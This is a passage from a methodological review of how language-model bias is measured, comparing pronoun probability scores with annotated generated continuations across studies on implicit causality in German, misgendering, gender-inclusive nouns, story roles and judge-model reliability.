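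Such tools can be biased themselves. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) tested four of them on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, so that any difference in scores comes from the tool. The gender polarity measure had the strongest bias, the sentiment measure had a moderate bias, and the regard measure had a weak one (scores for women and men differed by about 0.02). The toxicity classifier had none, at least on these simple sentences.

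Researchers increasingly use language models for the labelling. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two models' labels for 100 stories with the majority view of four people. The models matched the majority in 82% and 86% of cases when judging the characters' status, but in only 70% and 69% when identifying the main character, which is the task closest to asking whom a continuation is about. The human annotators agreed almost as well on the main character as on status, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't fully explain the models' lower accuracy there.

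Newer models do better on a related task. *What's the Point?* (2026) used language models to label which expressions refer to the same person or thing in documents from a sign-language corpus. On three documents that the researchers had labelled by hand, ChatGPT 5.2 was right in 82% to 88% of cases and the small open model gpt-oss:20b in 63% to 83%. Short German sentences with only two people should be easier, but these results don't justify skipping a check by hand.

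High overall agreement with human annotators can hide errors concentrated in one group or task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to detect stereotypes and found that it agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. The paper concludes that the judge is not a significant source of error, but the check covered 150 responses, spread over three tasks and several models and types of bias, which is too few to detect errors that affect one group more than another. The paper's simpler, rule-based labels were right in 98.5% of 200 cases, but all three errors occurred in the 50 cases from one task, in which models chose between continuations, so the error rate there was 6%.

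Comparisons with average human ratings can also make a model look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a model's ratings correlated with the average of three human ratings at .56 for how technical an answer was and .42 for how helpful it was. Both figures are higher than the agreement between individual people, likely because, as the paper points out, averaging removes much of the noise in human ratings.

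Two automatic methods may disagree about which texts are biased. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) searched machine translations for bias with a purpose-built detection program, then used a language model to check the results. The model confirmed 162 of 265 cases of gender bias (61%) and about 49% of all cases. Without human labels, it is unclear which method was right about the rest.

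Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half. The most common mistake was to miss a real effect. For results near the threshold of statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%.

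Accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1%. Today's models are stronger than those in the study and should make fewer errors, but this may not reduce the risk much. Agreement between human annotators on a task did not predict the risk at all, which is another reason to doubt that good agreement makes a judge safe to use. Researchers can also reach false conclusions by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect, so researchers should choose both before they see any results.

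Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A small human sample can also miss real effects. With 100 labels and a true share of one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models would usually go undetected.

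## Do the two methods agree when they are applied to the same model?

The two methods usually agree on whether a change to the prompt strengthens or weakens a preference. They agree less well on how strong the preference is, and in one German experiment they indicate preferences for different genders. The evidence comes from three studies that ran both methods on the same models and from a comparison of two papers about German GPT-2.

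### German GPT-2 and implicit causality

Zarrieß and colleagues compared the probabilities of "er" and "sie" in a German GPT-2, and Kankowski and colleagues had a German GPT-2 write complete sentences. The papers share three authors, both connectives and nearly all the verbs, so they look like a ready-made test of the two methods. But the models are not the same, and several other things differ too:

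| | pronoun scores | generated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| model | german-gpt2 | german-gpt2-larger |
| verbs | 40 | 38 |
| names | five first names, five surnames | 40 pairs of first names |
| what the percentage counts | prompts in which the subject's pronoun is more probable | usable continuations about the prompt's subject |
| decoding method | none | diverse beam search |

The results are still similar. Both models favoured the object, and neither came close to the human bias after "weil" (because). The next table shows the difference in subject preference between the two verb types, in percentage points. A positive number means the difference was in the same direction as in people. The pronoun scores are for first names, averaged over the two gender orders.

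| | people | pronoun scores | generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| after "weil" | 83 | 15 | not significant (p = 0.06) |
| after "sodass" (and so) | 73 | 12 | significant (p < 0.01) |

This agreement doesn't show that either measurement is accurate, because both exaggerate small preferences. The pronoun score records only the more probable pronoun, and diverse beam search favours likely texts. If both models had only a slight preference for the object, both methods could still have shown a strong one.

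The two methods also found a similar gender effect. With first names, the pronoun scores leaned towards "sie", which could simply have been due to its second meaning, "they". But Kankowski and colleagues report that almost all their models wrote more often about the woman than about the man, while people leaned slightly towards male subjects. In a finished sentence, the verb usually shows whether "sie" is singular or plural, so the ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation. (With surnames, the pronoun scores of GPT-2 leaned towards "er" instead.)

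### The other nine models

Kankowski and colleagues ran the same experiment on nine more models but report no pronoun scores for them. The table gives the correlation between each verb's subject shares after "weil" and after "sodass", which is strongly negative in people. The other columns give a test statistic for the difference between the verb types. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

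| | correlation | verb type after "weil" | verb type after "sodass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | −.94 | 681.3 | 487.8 |
| German GPT-2 | .24 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| mGPT | .04 | 0.2 | 33.2 |
| XGLM 0.6B | .27 | not tested | not tested |
| XGLM 1.7B | −.08 | 0.3 | 45.8 |
| XGLM 2.9B | .04 | 0.6 | 28.9 |
| XGLM 4.5B | −.19 | 3.8 | 26.2 |
| XGLM 7.5B | −.33 | 1.9 | 27.1 |
| German BLOOM 0.35B | .36 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
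| German BLOOM 1.5B | −.28 | 2.1 | 60.2 |
| German BLOOM 6.4B | −.48 | 15.9 | 49.9 |

(The numbers after the names are billions of parameters. XGLM 0.6B showed no overall interaction between verb type and connective, so the researchers did not test the connectives separately.)

Only German BLOOM 6.4B separated the verb types after "weil". It wrote about the subject in about 71% of cases after fascinate-type verbs and 41% after admire-type verbs, a difference of 30.4 points. The paper gives the human difference as 77.9 points, but Solstad and Bott's averages of 87.4% and 4.0% imply 83.4. The lower figure may come from the program's relabelling of the same human sentences, or it may be a slip, because people also wrote about the subject in 77.9% of cases when "sodass" followed admire-type verbs. The model's difference was about 39% or 36% of the human one, depending on which human figure is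 used.

The verb may still have affected the other models' results after "weil". With only 19 verbs of each type, the test can miss a modest difference, and the results for German GPT-2 and XGLM 4.5B were both just short of significance.

After "sodass", the models' results for fascinate-type verbs seem much more human-like. The models wrote about the object in 80.5% to 94.7% of cases, compared with 95.2% for people, though a model that always preferred the object would score 100%. Admire-type verbs are a harder test because people then refer to the subject in 77.9% of cases, and only two models did so in more than 60%. Nine of the ten models distinguished between the verb types, which is better evidence of human-like behavior than the high scores for fascinate-type verbs.

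Kankowski and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier than explanations because explanations are more varied, and because finding a plausible cause takes more knowledge of the world than continuing from where an event ended. Word frequency can't explain the difference, since "weil" is more common than "sodass". They link the general preference for the object to recency, because the object is the last person mentioned. The pronoun scores in the earlier table don't show the same advantage for "sodass", but the comparison involves two different models, so it is impossible to say whether the method is responsible.

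### Pronouns after differently framed prompts

Gao and Kreiss avoided that problem by applying both methods to the same six instruction-tuned models. Besides the word-association prompts described earlier, they had the models complete descriptions such as "There is a person with long hair" and choose from lists. They again varied whether the prompt contained an instruction or mentioned gender.

For probability scoring, they calculated the shares of "he", "she" and "they" at the first position after the prompt. For what they call the proportion of choices, they let the model answer each prompt ten times, with up to 50 tokens per answer, and counted the pronouns it chose. They then measured how far a change of wording moved each of the two distributions:

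distance = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|,

where g runs over the three pronouns and P₁ and P₂ are their shares under the two wordings. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two wordings lead to entirely different pronouns.

Both methods showed similar patterns across the three tasks where the researchers could compare them, but the distances were larger and more variable for the chosen pronouns than for the probabilities. Gao and Kreiss conclude that generated output often exaggerates bias, which they attribute to small shifts in probability that change which pronoun the model chooses. For example, a new wording might lower the probability of "he" from 55% to 45% and raise that of "they" from 45% to 55%. The distance between the probabilities would be 0.1, but if the model always wrote the more probable pronoun, the distance between its answers would be 1.

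Sampling noise may also explain some of the apparent exaggeration. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences between small samples don't cancel out. If a model wrote "he" and "they" equally often under both wordings, the true distance would be 0, but the average measured distance would be 0.18 with ten sampled answers per wording and 0.25 with only five usable ones. The researchers could have reduced this noise by drawing more answers, or estimated it by comparing two sets of answers to the same prompt.

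The result also concerns the effect of wording, not the overall level of bias. A new wording could change a model's answers more than its probabilities, even if both measures gave the same average rate of "he" across all wordings.

Many answers contained no usable pronoun. Depending on the model, the share was 9% to 82% after the plain description of a person and 61% to 100% in the association task without an instruction, where models wrote adjectives such as "strong" or "cool". In the completion task, they sometimes wrote "this person" or "the individual". Gao and Kreiss excluded a combination of model, task and wording from the comparison if more than 60% of its answers were unusable, which removed two to five of the eleven combinations per model.

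Probability scoring gives a result even for the excluded combinations. The researchers count this as an advantage, because it reveals tendencies that the model's answers do not show. The result can also mislead, because a share of 80% for "he" has little practical meaning if the model almost never writes a pronoun there.

They also checked whether answers that began with "they" later revealed a gender. They searched for words such as "woman", "husband" and "male", and found them in only 1.5% of these answers. The first pronoun was therefore a good guide to the rest of the text for these prompts, though the word list left out "he" and "she" and would have missed a later switch to either.

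The answer options in the prompts affect both methods. The published multiple-choice templates offer "He" and "They" when the prompt mentions pronouns, and "He" and "She" when it doesn't. If the experiment used these lists as printed, part of the shift towards "they" in this task comes from the change in options.

Gao and Kreiss also repeated an earlier benchmark by Dong and colleagues on four models. One of its measures reflects how often a model uses gendered words, and another is based on the raw scores the model gives those words. Adding "while inferring the described person's gender" to the instruction reduced both measures in all four models, the first by 0.22 to 0.65 and the second by 0.19 to 0.43. The sizes of these reductions aren't comparable because the measures have different scales.

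### Misgendering

Subramonian and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using three existing datasets that test whether a model uses a person's stated pronoun. MISGENDERED and RUFF contain sentences with a blank for the pronoun, while TANGO contains openings for the model to continue. The researchers converted each dataset so that they could apply both methods to it.

A MISGENDERED item gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs and then continues "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." For probability scoring, the researchers put "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in the blank in turn and recorded which version of the whole text the model gave the highest probability. For generation, they used two prompts: one stopped just before the blank, so the model could continue freely, and the other contained the complete text with the correct pronoun, to test whether the model would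 keep using it.

Converting TANGO was harder. The researchers let the model continue an opening, cut the continuation so that it contained only one pronoun, and made four versions, each with a different pronoun. They also had to change some verbs, for example from "she was" to "they were". They then scored the four versions.

Across six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, the methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of items about people who use "xe". Two unrelated tests would also conflict on about 20% of items if each passed 89% of them, so the researchers calculated a correlation between the verdicts, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the range of this correlation across models and pronouns, using the prompts that stop before the blank.

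| dataset | original form | correlation between the two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | sentences with a blank | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | sentences with a blank | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | openings to continue | 0.40 to 0.76 |

For MISGENDERED, whether a model fills the blank correctly barely helps predict whether it will misgender the same person in its own text. The two methods could still give the same overall rate of misgendering. If a model misgendered every person with the same probability of 10%, nobody could predict which items it would get wrong, so the correlation would be zero even if both methods measured a rate of 10%. The correlations therefore show only that one method can't replace the other for individual items.

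The correlations are higher for TANGO because the sentences used for probability scoring came from the model's own texts, so both methods used the same words before the pronoun. The model also wrote the words after the pronoun, having already chosen it, so they may fit that pronoun best. The researchers point out that the two results are therefore not independent. The agreement would probably be lower if someone else had written the sentences.

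Sampling alone causes some of the conflict. If the winning pronoun has a share q of the pronouns' combined probability, Subramonian and colleagues calculate, a text that starts with a pronoun will start with a different one with probability 1 − q. The conflict can be far greater if the words after the blank decide which pronoun wins. In an invented example, "he" has a share of 60% and "she" 40%, but the rest of the sentence is three times as likely after "she". The version with "she" then wins by 1.2 to 0.6, although the model would write "he" in 60% of texts. (Different pronouns need not mean conflicting verdicts, because both could be wrong.)

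Some of the conflicts counted in the 20.2% figure are labelling errors caused by the first-pronoun rule described in the previous section. The researchers don't report how often the methods would conflict if humans labelled the continuations instead.

The two researchers who read 2,400 of the texts also noticed patterns that neither method measured. Some texts used the stated pronouns correctly but added gendered words, and others contradicted the pronouns, such as one stating that an Elizabeth who uses "he" is a girl. These gendered words were more common in MISGENDERED, which uses names, than in RUFF, which uses occupations. The researchers recorded added gendered words separately from wrong pronouns, because whether a word such as "woman" misgenders someone depends on the person and the context. Several texts commented on the pronouns. Models also tended to give everyone in a story the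 same pronouns, so a doctor who uses "she" would have a patient who uses "she".

### Gender-inclusive language

The two methods contradict each other most clearly in German. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested whether models treat gender-neutral nouns as neutral. Each prompt contained a sentence about a group, such as sportsmen, sportswomen or athletes, followed by the start of a second sentence, such as "It was obvious that some of the". They compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. In a separate experiment, models continued similar prompts by eight tokens in English and ten in German. Annotators recorded the gender of any people mentioned and whether those people belonged to the group in the first sentence.

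In English, the most probable word usually matched the group, with "men" after sportsmen, "women" after sportswomen and "people" after athletes. But the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, was also biased towards masculine words. After a neutral noun, "men" was three times as probable as "women", and after a feminine noun, "people" was 21% less probable than "men". In a singular version with pronouns, "he" was almost nine times as probable as "they" after a neutral noun.

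The generated plural texts showed little of this. Of 630 continuations, 396 referred back to the group, and these almost always kept its gender. The two results are compatible, because one word can be more probable than another and still be too rare to appear in the generated texts. Suppose the probabilities of the next word after "athletes" are 0.3 for "people", 0.003 for "men" and 0.001 for "women" (invented numbers). "Men" is three times as probable as "women", but we would expect fewer than one of 210 sampled continuations to begin with "men". Bartl and colleagues describe the generated texts as based on the most probable tokens. If they used greedy decoding, the second most probable word could never appear at that position.

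German has more ways to refer to a mixed group. The researchers tested one model, LeoLM Mistral 7B, on ten professions in eight forms each. The forms included the masculine "Tierärzte" (vets), the feminine "Tierärztinnen", both joined by "und", and spellings such as "Tierärzt\*innen", which also include non-binary people. "Männer" (men) was always more probable than "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons), even when the first sentence was about "Tierärztinnen".

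In the 160 German continuations, however, the model mostly kept the gender of the group. Feminine nouns led to feminine continuations, and inclusive forms mostly led to neutral ones. The continuation often named both the women and the men when the first sentence did. The two methods therefore disagree about feminine nouns, since the probabilities alone would suggest that the model ignores them.

Bartl and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the model often repeating the first sentence's noun, which was not one of the three candidates. The probabilities therefore showed only which of the three candidates was most likely, although the model would normally have written another word.

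Another possible explanation is that "Männer" in a continuation may introduce a group of men standing nearby instead of referring to the vets. In the annotated texts, 60 of the 160 German continuations did not refer back to the first group, but a next-word probability doesn't show whether a word refers back. In a similar case in the English texts, a sentence about husbands continues with their wives.

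Tokenization may also have affected the comparison. When a candidate word consisted of several tokens, the researchers used only the probability of the first one, because later tokens are easy to predict and would have inflated an average. If the model splits "Männer" into several tokens but not "Frauen", the score for "Männer" also includes the probability of every other word that starts with the same token. The paper does not list which German words were split, so the size of this effect is unknown.

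The generated texts aren't a fully reliable standard either. Three people annotated the English texts, with a kappa of .76 for gender and .67 for whether the text referred back to the group. One author annotated the German texts as a pilot. Those texts came from two sentence templates, while the probabilities came from 44.

The methods did agree that inclusive forms make a difference. These forms raised the probabilities of "Frauen" and "Personen" compared with the masculine form and led to more neutral continuations.

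### Which causes can the studies separate?

Decoding, missing candidate words, labelling rules and different prompts can each make the methods disagree. No single study separates all four.

Sieker and colleagues varied the decoding method while keeping the models and prompts the same, but they had very few continuations and no pronoun scores to compare them with. Subramonian and colleagues generated five texts per prompt, which helps show the effect of sampling. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a conflict if all five texts use the same pronoun and a different one scores highest in the template. If the texts use different pronouns, at least one must conflict with the template. The texts varied most for people who use "xe", and the two methods also conflicted most for this group on MISGENDERED.

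Researchers can only detect missing candidate words by looking at what the model writes when it uses none of the scored words. Bartl and colleagues did this for German nouns, and Gao and Kreiss reported the share of answers without a pronoun for every model and prompt. We can't tell from the two German GPT-2 papers how much missing words contributed to their results, because nobody scored pronouns with the model that wrote the sentences.

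Only the misgendering study can isolate the effect of labelling rules, because it applied the automatic rule and human judgement to the same texts. In the German GPT-2 comparison, the labelling program's accuracy on model-written sentences is unknown.

Gao and Kreiss measured the effect of prompt wording directly by changing the wording while keeping the model and the method the same. The misgendering study provides a smaller test because it used two kinds of generation prompt. Models used pronouns more consistently when the prompt contained one more use of the correct pronoun, but on MISGENDERED the correlation with the template verdicts stayed close to zero.

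A researcher could separate the causes by using one model and one set of prompts, saving the complete list of next-word probabilities, sampling many continuations without modifying those probabilities, and labelling some by hand. The share of "she" among the sampled first pronouns should match the calculated share, apart from random error. Adding the continuations that begin with other words would show the effect of missing candidates, and replacing the hand labels with automatic ones would show the effect of the labelling rule. Subramonian and colleagues came closest to this design, but they compared only right and wrong verdicts, not the pronouns' probabilities, so their results don't show how much of the 20.2% conflict is due to ordinary sampling.

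## What do complete, annotated continuations reveal that a pronoun score cannot?

In the prompt "Mary fascinated Peter because", the researcher has already asked for an explanation by supplying "because", so a pronoun score can't show whether the model would have explained the event without that word. The score also leaves out the explanation itself, so it misses cases where a model picks the human-like pronoun and then writes nonsense.

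### Three linked levels

Kankowski and colleagues describe human expectations about the next clause on three levels. After "Mary fascinated Peter", people expect the next clause to relate to the first in a particular way, usually by explaining it. That relation affects whom they expect to read about, with Mary more likely in an explanation and Peter more likely in a consequence. The choice of person then affects the wording, as people tend to use a short form such as "she" for someone they expected to read about and a longer one, such as a name, for someone they didn't.

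People infer the link between two sentences even without a connective. *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* gives two continuations of "John impressed Bill". In "He was a fabulous young man", "he" is John, and in "He decided to hire this fabulous young man", "he" is Bill.

Without a connective in the prompt, the share of continuations about the subject therefore depends on how often the model writes each kind of link:

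P(subject) = Σ_k P(k) × P(subject | k),

where k runs over the kinds of link. Suppose a model matches Solstad and Bott's participants exactly, writing about the subject of fascinate-type verbs in 87.4% of explanations and 4.8% of consequences. If 80% of its continuations are explanations and the rest are consequences, 71% are about the subject. If only 15% are explanations, the share falls to 17%. A score taken after "because" would be the same in both cases.

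The form of the expression matters because a pronoun's probability combines two preferences. Leaving aside subjects that come late,

P(she) = P(Mary) × P(she | Mary),

where the last factor is the share of references to Mary that use "she". Suppose a model writes about Peter in 55% of cases and about Mary in 45%, but uses a pronoun for Peter only 70% of the time and for Mary 95% of the time. Then "she" has a probability of 0.43 and "he" 0.39, so the pronoun score favours Mary. An error in this direction is realistic, since people and models both use more pronouns for subjects than for objects.

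### Explanations after a comma

Kankowski and colleagues tested which links people and models choose by removing the connective and ending the prompt with a comma, as in "Maria faszinierte Peter,". Thirty German speakers wrote 1,200 continuations. Explanations made up 82.2% of the continuations after fascinate-type verbs and 80.6% after admire-type verbs. In an earlier experiment, where the prompt ended with a full stop, participants wrote explanations in about 60% of cases. A comma suggests that a subordinate clause will follow, and explanations often take that form.

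The ten base models wrote 3,040 continuations each. Explanations made up at most 37.5% of the continuations that the labelling program could classify for either verb type. German BLOOM 1.5B came closest to people, with 35.2% after fascinate-type verbs and 28.5% after admire-type verbs.

After fascinate-type verbs, the models mostly wrote temporal clauses with "als" (as, when), which made up between 54.3% and 93.7% of the classified continuations. After admire-type verbs, temporal links were in the majority in only one model, and explanations were the most common link in two.

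Explanations probably make up an even smaller share of everything the models wrote, because the program left out at least 39.9% of each model's texts, many of them relative clauses. If none of the omitted texts was an explanation, a share of 37.5% would fall to about 23%.

When the models could choose the connective themselves, none wrote a consequence that the program could identify, and none used "sodass" (and so). Nine of the ten had earlier distinguished between the two verb types after "sodass". This was the models' most human-like behaviour, but it appeared only when the researchers supplied the word.

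The design may exaggerate the difference between models and people. Diverse beam search favours likely openings, so "als" could begin most of a model's texts even if it were only slightly more probable than "weil". Kankowski and colleagues also point to an English corpus in which writers mostly left causal links unmarked but usually marked temporal ones with a connective. If the models' training data follow the same pattern, a prompt that encourages a connective will favour temporal links. Ending the prompts with full stops would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to identify the links by hand.

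Newer base models did no better. In their study of instruction tuning, Kankowski and colleagues gave comma prompts to Llama 3 models and Mistral NeMo. The base versions wrote explanations in only 15–17% of the classified continuations, while most of the instruction-tuned versions wrote more. Yet after "weil" and "sodass", the base version of Mistral NeMo distinguished between the verb types much as people do, with a correlation of −.73 between the two biases, compared with −.94 in people. Testing only whom the model mentions after a given connective would not have shown how rarely it writes explanations.

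### Pronouns, names and demonstratives

Two further experiments by Kankowski and colleagues tested the form of the expression used to refer to a person. Such a test needs many references to both people, including the one writers would rarely choose. In the human experiment that served as the standard, participants therefore had to write about a specified person. For the models, the researchers used the constrained decoding described earlier and generated 1,000 continuations for each combination of verb type, person and gender order.

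The human standard is less clear at this level than at the other two. Bott and Solstad, in *Predictability affects the production of referring expressions across remention biases*, describe conflicting findings on whether people use simpler forms for expected persons. In the data that Kankowski and colleagues used, participants always referred to the subject with a pronoun. They used slightly more pronouns for the object when it was the expected person.

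All the models used more pronouns for the subject than for the object, as people do. But after "weil", none used significantly more pronouns for an expected object than for an unexpected one, and some did the opposite. After "sodass", for which there are no human data, almost all the models tended to use more pronouns for the less expected object, and this effect was significant in two of the German BLOOM models.

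After "sodass", admire-type verbs seem to have raised the share of pronouns for both the subject and the object, which has little to do with whom people expect to be mentioned. All the models used more pronouns for the subjects of admire-type verbs than for those of fascinate-type verbs. Alone, this result would look like an effect of expectation, because people expect the subjects of admire-type verbs there. But most of the models also tended to use more pronouns for the objects of admire-type verbs, whom people don't expect.

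The models also used demonstratives such as "diese" (this one) for the subject in up to 7.2% of cases. German speakers do this only in special contexts.

The lack of an expectation effect is weak evidence, because humans show only a small effect with these prompts. The human effect is clearer when both people in a prompt have the same gender, but Kankowski and colleagues excluded those prompts so that their program could label the continuations reliably.

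### Does the explanation make sense?

Sieker and colleagues give the example "Jonathan admired Charlotte because she handed him a pineapple". The sentence is bias-congruent because it continues with the object, Charlotte, as people also tend to do after "admired", but handing someone a pineapple is a weak reason for admiration. "Jonathan shocked Charlotte because she didn't think he would steal" makes sense, although it continues with the less expected person.

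A pronoun score would count the pineapple example in the model's favour and the theft example against it, and so would a program that only identifies the subject of each finished sentence. Longer texts don't solve this problem unless someone also judges their meaning.

Huynh and colleagues asked native English speakers to rate GPT-2's continuations of 1,000 prompts. Three people rated how reasonable each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had first replaced offensive continuations and removed repetitions by hand, so that raters could concentrate on the reasoning. Even so, only 32% had an average rating of 4 or more. One of the poor ones was "The mother approached the father because she was afraid of him".

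GPT-2's continuations often gave fear as the explanation. The model produced "he was afraid of her" about a male subject 521 times and "she was afraid of him" about a female subject 476 times, together about one in seven of its 6,888 continuations. After any verb that biases people towards the subject, either phrase counts as bias-congruent, whether or not fear explains the event.

GPT-2's pronoun preferences had followed the human bias more closely for frequent verbs, but its explanations for those verbs received lower ratings. Huynh and colleagues warn against generalising this result, because the rated sample did not cover the full range of verb frequencies.

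Sieker and colleagues collected 5,120 judgements from forty German speakers, who separately rated how natural a continuation was and how much sense it made as an explanation (coherence), among other things. The table gives the average ratings out of 5 for plain prompts and for extended prompts, which already named a cause.

| continuations | natural, plain | coherent, plain | natural, extended | coherent, extended |
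|---|---|---|---|---|
| models, diverse beam search | 3.55 | 2.87 | 3.69 | 3.06 |
| models, nucleus sampling | 3.26 | 2.55 | 2.90 | 2.04 |
| models, typical sampling | 3.26 | 2.74 | 2.99 | 2.24 |
| people, bias-congruent | 4.77 | 4.75 | 4.56 | 4.61 |
| people, bias-incongruent | 3.82 | 3.20 | 4.54 | 4.37 |

The models' continuations were rated 0.5 to 0.9 points higher for naturalness than for coherence. People's bias-incongruent explanations of plain prompts also showed this gap, at 0.6 points. The models differed from people mainly in coherence, where they were rated below both human groups throughout.

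Bias-congruent continuations received higher coherence ratings than bias-incongruent ones under all three decoding methods, so the pronoun is related to quality. But with nucleus sampling, naming a cause in the prompt raised the share of bias-congruent pronouns from 53% to 75%, while the average coherence rating fell from 2.55 to 2.04. The higher share also differed from human behavior, since people lose their bias when the prompt already contains the cause.

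Researchers can't easily replace the human raters with standard measures of similarity to human texts. Sieker and colleagues tried three, and the best correlated with the coherence ratings at only .18.

### Roles and agency in whole stories

A pronoun can reveal a character's gender but not what the character does, so stories with equal numbers of men and women can still portray them unequally. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), which relies on the ratio of male to female identifiers, acknowledges that this ratio may oversimplify roles and agency. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3's stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power.

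Characters' roles can also reveal stereotypes about other groups. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), models wrote stories about a star student who mentors a struggling student in a foreign-language class. In one, a girl has trouble reading and writing Spanish, although it is her native language. The stereotype is in casting her as the student who needs help, which a score based on the pronoun "she" would miss.

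Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, annotated characters' roles directly. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 594 stories of about 500 words on everyday topics such as online banking, each "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled the main character's age, who solved the central problem and who helped, without seeing the age in the prompt. The researchers also read many of the stories.

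When the prompt gave no age, the main characters had a median age of 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Only 24% of these stories stated an age, so Claude estimated it in the rest from clues such as career stage. The median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age, so the estimates probably didn't produce the result.

In the stories about older adults, a younger person helped the main character in about 55% of cases and someone of a similar age in 8%. Older characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest signs of lost control come from the researchers' reading of the stories. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home for his safety, and in another, a refrigerator locks a drawer of food to protect its owner. Such scenes could score as caring on a measure of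 emotional tone.

Some of the pattern may come from the prompt, because "a story for an older adult" can also mean a story for an older reader. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur, so the stories provide less evidence than the same number of independent stories would.

Counting words in complete stories does not always capture roles. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used word lists to compare 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models had written for a daughter or a son. The stories for sons had 8.5% more words related to agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer related to communion (warmth and relationships) than those for daughters.

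Three reviewers then compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed. The differences in word counts correlated with their ratings at .67 for communion, but at only .25 for agency and .04 for ability. Neither of the lower figures was reliably different from zero. One likely reason is that the counts cover every character, so a brave dragon would raise the agency count even if the child in the story did nothing. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore interpret their large-scale results as differences in vocabulary, not as direct evidence about what the main characters do.

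### Other uses of the finished texts

Complete texts also make it easier to treat models like participants in an experiment. Researchers can exclude ungrammatical continuations, whereas a pronoun score includes prompts that the model would have continued with gibberish. They can also analyze human and model data with the same kind of regression, because each human or model continuation is a single observation, for instance about the subject or the object. Kankowski and colleagues did this, although the human analysis also had to account for differences between participants.

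Researchers can use stored continuations to answer questions they didn't have when they collected them. For example, they could rate the coherence of the continuations about Mary and Peter, or sort the explanations by the kind of cause they give. If they had saved only two pronoun probabilities per prompt, they would have to run the models again to do either.

### How far probability scoring can go

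Probability scoring can also test words other than pronouns, such as connectives. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) tested whether a model's most probable connective belonged to the right group, such as "so" and "therefore" or "however" and "nevertheless". *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) replaced connectives in existing texts, for example "however" with "since", and checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to the original. For some kinds of link, they did so in 96% to 99% of cases.

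The same idea applied to the comma prompts would give exact probabilities for "weil", "als" and "sodass" that do not depend on a decoding method, so it could show whether diverse beam search exaggerated the preference for "als". But a list of connectives covers only some of the links. Participants used 27 connectives after the comma, 12 of which never came first in their clause. Only 35.9% of the explanations used "weil", and about a fifth had no connective. Some connectives are also ambiguous, as "since" and "while" are in English.

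Scoring works better for the form of an expression. Kankowski and colleagues allowed only a few forms as the first word, so they could have compared the probabilities of "sie", "Maria" and "diese" directly. They would have needed complete sentences only to check that "sie" was the subject.

Coherence is harder to score with probabilities. A researcher could compare the probability of the pineapple explanation with that of "because she was a great dancer", but this would only show which of the two the model favours, not whether it would write either. "Pineapple" is also a rare word, which lowers a sentence's probability even where the word makes sense. A high probability does not guarantee coherence either. *When Context Misleads* found evidence that models trained on Dutch show coherence illusions, in which an incoherent text passes for a coherent one.

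The main obstacle to scoring whole stories is that someone must first write the alternatives. A researcher could compare an ending in which the father decides about the renovation with one in which his daughter does, but hardly anyone would have thought to include the refrigerator.

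## What changes with chat models, reasoning models and closed models?

A pronoun score relies on the model's next token continuing the researcher's sentence, as it does with a base model. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer messages, so its next token is the first token of a reply. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how prompts for such models contain special tokens for the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the user's message and the start of the reply. If the user's message is "Mary fascinated Peter because", the reply may begin with "she", but it may also begin with "Sure", a repetition of the sentence, a refusal or several paragraphs of reasoning.

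Suppose the model usually repeats the sentence, so the first token of its reply is "Mary" with a probability of 0.90, "she" with 0.06 and "he" with 0.01 (invented numbers). The pronoun score for Mary is 86%, but it covers only the 7% of replies that start with "she" or "he". In most of the others, the pronoun comes after the repeated "because", where the model's preference may be different.

An instruction-tuned model can assign almost all the probability to a single opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured this on school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995, and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million. Forcing the model to start with a less likely token hardly changed how many problems it solved. In the base model,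 where the probabilities were more evenly spread, the same change lowered the success rate from 70% to 55%. The tuned model's opening probabilities therefore reveal little about the content of its answers.

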